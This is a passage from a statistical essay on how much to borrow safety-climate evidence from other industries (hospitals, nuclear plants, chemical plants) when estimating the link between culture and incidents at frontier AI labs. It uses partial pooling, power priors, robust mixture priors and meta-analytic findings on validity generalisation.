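where s is the standard error of the labs' own estimate and t is the standard deviation of the true correlations across settings. With s = 0.41 and t = 0.21, the weight is 0.79. With t = 0.5, it is 0.40. This is the same calculation as the Bayesian update, with t as the standard deviation of the prior.

| Spread between settings (t) | Weight on the cross-industry average | Estimated correlation at the labs | 95% interval |
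|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (complete pooling) | 1 | −0.24 | Average taken as exact |
| 0.1 | 0.94 | −0.25 | −0.42 to −0.07 |
| 0.21 | 0.79 | −0.30 | −0.59 to 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | −0.40 | −0.78 to 0.19 |
| Unlimited (no pooling) | 0 | −0.50 | −0.87 to 0.25 |

The calculations in the table use −0.24 as the exact value for the average setting. Allowing for uncertainty in that average only reduces the weight from 0.79 to about 0.77.

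Partial pooling assumes that groups are exchangeable, meaning that we don't know in advance in which direction any one group differs from the others, though the differences may be large. Hospitals and chemical plants are exchangeable if nobody can say beforehand which has the stronger relation between climate and accidents. But if there is good reason to expect a weaker relation at frontier labs than elsewhere, pulling their estimate towards −0.24 biases it. A larger t reduces that bias without removing it, so it is better to pull the estimate towards a different value.

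### How uncertain the spread is

Estimating t requires data from many settings. Suppose a researcher knew the true correlation in each setting exactly, and these correlations had a standard deviation of 0.21. The next table shows the values of t compatible with that standard deviation if true correlations follow a bell curve.

| Number of settings | 95% interval for t | Weight on the cross-industry average |
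|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.11 to 1.32 | 0.93 to 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.13 to 0.60 | 0.91 to 0.31 |
| 11 | 0.15 to 0.37 | 0.89 to 0.55 |
| 30 | 0.17 to 0.28 | 0.86 to 0.68 |

The meta-analysis had eleven studies, so the right weight could easily be anywhere from a little over half to nine-tenths. The true range is wider, because each study's correlation is itself an estimate with some error. The labs' own data do little to narrow it, since a correlation of −0.5 is only about 1.3 times as probable if t = 0.21 as if t = 0.5.

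A Bayesian researcher therefore also needs a prior for t. Gelman (2006), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, shows how much this choice matters, using data on coaching programmes at eight schools for the SAT, an American university admissions test. A uniform prior, which treats all values of the spread as equally likely, gave sensible results with all eight schools. The spread was probably below 20 points on a test scored from 200 to 800. With only three of the schools, the same prior left a good deal of probability on unrealistically large spreads, which would lead to too little pooling.

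Another popular choice, the inverse-gamma prior, looks neutral but can concentrate the probability close to zero, which leads to too much pooling. Its results also depend on an arbitrary setting that researchers often leave at a software default. Gelman recommends the uniform prior when there are at least about five groups and a half-Cauchy prior when there are fewer. The half-Cauchy favours small spreads but has a long tail that allows for large ones. Polson and Scott (2012), in *On the Half-Cauchy Prior for a Global Scale Parameter*, also argue for it as the default. In simulations, *Selection of inverse gamma and half-t priors for hierarchical models* (2021) found that half-t priors, which include the half-Cauchy, produced less bias than inverse-gamma priors in most settings.

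The analyst still has to choose the scale of the half-Cauchy, and half of its probability lies below that value. A scale of 0.3, which seems reasonable for correlations, leaves a 19% probability that t is greater than 1. A t that large would make correlations stronger than 0.65 common, and the evidence from industry gives no reason to believe this. In such cases, Gelman advises treating the prior as provisional and adding the knowledge that makes the result look wrong.

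### Counting outside evidence at a discount

A power prior is a more direct way to rely less on data from other industries. *Incorporating historical controls in clinical trials with longitudinal outcomes* credits the idea to Ibrahim and Chen, who raised the likelihood of the earlier data to a power between 0, which ignores those data, and 1, which counts them in full. *Challenges of using external data in clinical trials* explains that a power of 0.25 is like adding a quarter of the earlier patients to the new trial.

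*The Influence of Baseline Marijuana Use on Treatment of Cocaine Dependence* gives two reasons to discount older data. A large old dataset can overwhelm a small new one, and the two samples may differ. Both apply when combining data from nine AI labs with data from 448 groups in other industries.

Suppose a researcher counts the benchmark prior at a quarter of its weight. Its information falls from 22.7 to 5.7, slightly less than the 6.0 from the nine labs. The posterior mean on Fisher's scale is

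(5.7 × −0.24 + 6.0 × −0.549) / 11.7 = −0.40

The standard deviation rises from 0.19 to 1 / √11.7 = 0.29.

| Power | Equivalent spread between settings (t) | Posterior mean and standard deviation (z scale) | Correlation and 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | −0.30, 0.19 | −0.30 (−0.59 to 0.06) |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | −0.35, 0.24 | −0.33 (−0.67 to 0.12) |
| 0.25 | 0.42 | −0.40, 0.29 | −0.38 (−0.75 to 0.17) |
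| 0.1 | 0.66 | −0.46, 0.35 | −0.43 (−0.82 to 0.21) |
| 0 | Unlimited | −0.55, 0.41 | −0.50 (−0.87 to 0.25) |

Giving less weight to evidence from the other industries makes the culture score look better here, because the labs' hypothetical result is stronger than the benchmark. If the labs' result had been +0.5, lowering the power to 0.25 would have moved the estimate from −0.07 to +0.16.

The second column shows that discounting has the same effect as assuming a larger spread between settings, since cutting the weight to a quarter is equivalent to doubling t. The benchmark prior is heavily discounted even at a power of 1. Complete pooling of the 448 groups would provide about 18 times as much information as the prior, so each group counts for only about 5% of its full weight.

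According to *Challenges of using external data in clinical trials*, the main criticism of power priors is that the power is hard to choose. Researchers can give the power its own prior and let the data adjust it, but data from only nine labs would change it very little. Publishing results for several values of the power is more honest.

### Priors that give way when the data disagree

A fixed discount applies whether or not the new data agree with the old. *Robust meta-analytic-predictive priors in clinical trials with historical control information* (Schmidli, Gsteiger and colleagues, 2014) proposes a prior that adapts to how well they agree. It mixes an informative prior, estimated from earlier trials by partial pooling, with a vague one. If the new data fit the earlier trials, the mixture behaves almost like the informative prior. If they conflict, the vague prior dominates.

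A mixture prior for the frontier labs might give 80% probability to the benchmark prior and 20% to the very wide prior. The analyst updates each prior as before, then uses Bayes' theorem to adjust the 80% and 20% weights according to how well each prior predicted the labs' result.

| Correlation at the nine labs | Probability of the benchmark prior afterwards | Estimate with the mixture | Estimate with the benchmark alone |
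|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 90% | −0.31 | −0.30 |
| +0.5 | 71% | +0.08 | −0.07 |
| +0.89 | 3% | +0.83 | +0.11 |

The last row treats the correlation between the AI Safety Index scores and the 2026 break-ins as an ordinary correlation. The mixture would then give almost no weight to the evidence from other industries, and its estimate would imply that better-graded labs are much more dangerous. The shared testing contractor and differences in disclosure could produce that pattern without any effect of culture. A robust prior does not distinguish between a conflict caused by real differences at the labs and one caused by distorted data. This is less of a problem in a randomised trial, because random assignment removes most such distortions. At the labs, researchers would have to deal with shared causes and confounders before using a mixture.

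van Rosmalen, Dejardin and colleagues, in *Including historical data in the analysis of clinical trials*, compare power priors, robust priors and several alternatives, and they also assess whether the historical and current data are comparable. For frontier labs, that assessment is the hard part.

### The case for transfer

Psychologists faced a similar question about hiring tests. A test's correlation with job performance varied widely between studies, so many employers believed that its validity depended on the particular job and company. From 1977, Frank Schmidt and John Hunter argued that much of this variation came from small samples, unreliable measurements and restricted ranges of scores. Once they corrected for these problems, many tests seemed to work in almost every setting, so a company could use a well-studied test without running its own validation study. This approach is called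 validity generalisation.

If validity evidence from other industries carried over to safety climate at AI developers, nine labs would not need to validate a questionnaire themselves. The best evidence for this is *Safety climate and safety outcomes* (Jiang, Lavaysse and Probst, 2018), a meta-analysis of 120 samples with 81,213 people that uses Hunter and Schmidt's methods. It compares universal questionnaires, which would suit any workplace, with industry-specific ones that mention particular hazards or procedures, such as a truck driver's delivery deadlines.

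| Outcome | Correlation with universal measures | Correlation with industry-specific measures | Range covering 80% of settings, all measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety behaviour | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.30 to 0.67 |
| Perceived risk of the job | −0.38 | −0.51 | −0.59 to −0.20 |
| Accidents and injuries | −0.17 | −0.10 | −0.31 to 0.03 |
| Other adverse events, such as errors and near misses | −0.32 | −0.09 | −0.39 to 0.05 |

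Industry-specific questionnaires predicted behaviour and perceived risk better, while universal ones predicted other adverse events better. The two types did not differ significantly on accidents after Jiang and colleagues adjusted for the industry's injury rate and for whether the accidents came before or after the survey. Universal questionnaires seem to predict accidents at least as well as specialised ones, which suggests that a frontier lab could begin with an existing questionnaire.

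In *The Development and Validation of a Cross-Industry Safety Climate Measure*, Beus, Payne and colleagues (2017) give reason to think that safety climate can be measured similarly across industries. They collected 1,504 items from 62 existing questionnaires and removed 570 that did not fit their definition of safety climate, but only 32 for being too specific to an industry. The remaining items covered seven topics, including leaders' commitment to safety, communication and training. Across five samples from several industries and cultures, answers on the seven topics reflected a single overall factor.

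However, the results for accidents do not meet Schmidt and Hunter's standard. One common test of validity generalisation is whether the 80% range excludes zero, so that the relation has the expected sign in at least nine out of ten settings. The relations with behaviour and perceived risk pass this test easily, while those with accidents and other adverse events narrowly fail. Sampling error accounted for only about 9% of the variation between the accident studies, far below the 75% that Schmidt and Hunter used as a rule of thumb for treating all the variation as an artefact.

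Accident studies that measured climate first had correlations about 0.13 closer to zero than the others. The overall average before correction was −0.13, so the prospective correlation could be close to zero. Jiang and colleagues analysed only individual employees' perceptions, because too few studies compared whole organisations, and group-level correlations tend to be stronger. Their figures are therefore a poor replacement for the −0.24, but they weaken the idea that questionnaires predict accidents equally well everywhere.

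### The case against transfer

The outcomes differ most. The benchmark correlation concerns injuries to workers, whereas the worst harms from an AI model would happen to other people. A company can have a good record on one kind of safety and fail on another. After the Texas City explosion, the independent panel that examined BP's US refineries found that the company had mistaken falling injury rates for evidence that its processes were safe. Similarly, a frontier lab could have almost no workplace injuries and still release a dangerous model.

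Research staff also differ from plant operators. *Safety-Specific Leadership, Goal Orientation, and Near-Miss Recognition*, a study of construction workers, warns that its results may not apply to nuclear power, where staff tend to be better educated. AI companies differ from construction sites at least as much as nuclear plants do.

The closest setting to a research company in this literature is probably a university. Keiser and Payne (2017), in *Safety Climate Measurement*, surveyed 746 people in five kinds of university laboratory. They found that the same general questionnaire did not measure safety climate equivalently across the five, so two laboratories of different kinds with the same underlying climate could get different scores. A ranking of frontier labs alongside chemical plants would have the same problem.

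In the computer laboratories, people who rated the safety climate higher reported fewer injuries in the previous year. The correlation was −0.30 for the general questionnaire and −0.53 for one with laboratory-specific examples. This is weak support for using a tailored survey at frontier labs, because there were only 61 respondents, the injuries came before the survey, and the examples included extension cords, stepladders and microwaves. The correlations were close to zero in the neighbouring category, laboratories that study human subjects.

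Keiser and Payne suggest that specific questions help most where safety is less prominent, because staff are unsure what counts as a risk. Staff at a frontier lab may be similarly unsure, since "safety" could mean office accidents, offensive chatbot answers, stolen model weights or a model that escapes from a test. A universal questionnaire may therefore confuse them. A questionnaire about model risks would be clearer but, unlike the universal one, would have no track record.

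The labs are also growing fast. Colleagues develop shared perceptions of safety by working together, so if half the staff joined within the past year, those perceptions may not have formed yet, and a survey score could soon be out of date. The labs also lack a stable regulator that defines and records the same events year after year. Part of the relation in the nuclear study may exist only because the regulator measured plant performance consistently.

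Some of the differences could make the relation stronger. People at a plant have a personal reason to avoid accidents, whatever their managers say. When the danger falls on outsiders, how much staff attend to safety may depend more on what leaders reward, so leaders' commitment to safety could matter more. The correlation would also be stronger if culture varied more between labs than between plants.

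On balance, the known differences point towards a weaker relation, which makes exchangeability doubtful. A researcher could respond by centring the discounted prior on zero. With a power of 0.25, this would change the estimate from −0.38 to −0.28. These estimates differ by 0.10, compared with 0.19 at full weight, where the benchmark and sceptical priors gave −0.30 and −0.11. Discounting therefore reduces the disagreement between people who trust the evidence from other industries and people who don't, but it leaves both with wide intervals.

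### Which outside criterion comes closest

Worker injuries are the most common criterion in the meta-analyses, but other industries record outcomes that look more like failures at a frontier lab.

| Outside criterion | Resemblance to frontier labs | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear inspection findings | Outsiders judge whether a company follows its safety procedures | A finding is not itself a harm, and some findings reflect inspectors' opinions of culture |
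| Chemical releases | Something escapes containment and can harm people outside the company | Physical equipment often causes the release, and companies keep many of the records |
| Harm to hospital patients | Highly trained staff can harm people who are not employees | Staff usually know which patient they are treating, while a lab rarely knows its users |

Patient safety in hospitals is the closest comparison for harm to users. The two have a similar confounder, since hospitals with sicker patients will have more deaths, just as labs with more users will have more complaints. Health care supplied 21 of the 120 samples in the meta-analysis by Jiang and colleagues, more than any other sector. But before using these samples, a researcher would have to separate harm to patients from injuries to staff, because only harm to patients resembles harm from a model.

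Chemical releases are a better comparison for a model that escapes from a test, though the evidence from the multinational chemical company was weak. Inspection findings are the closest match for audits that check whether a lab did what it promised. None of the three is much use as a comparison for an AI-assisted biological attack.

Relying on only the most similar industry can give a wider prior than averaging many settings. Suppose a researcher uses only the nuclear study's 2011 correlation of −0.20 with cross-cutting inspection findings, from 63 sites. If the standard deviation between settings is 0.21, two randomly chosen settings differ by about 0.21 × √2 = 0.30. Combining this with the nuclear study's standard error of 0.13 gives a prior with a standard deviation of 0.32, compared with 0.21 from the average of many settings. The nuclear study would be the better guide only if its true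 correlation were typically within about 0.18 of the labs'.

Researchers can test part of this without data from frontier labs by leaving out one industry at a time, predicting its correlation from the others, and comparing the prediction with what studies in that industry found. If hospitals were as predictable from factories and power plants as factories are from one another, borrowing for frontier labs would look more reasonable. A large prediction error for hospitals would be a reason to use a power well below 1.
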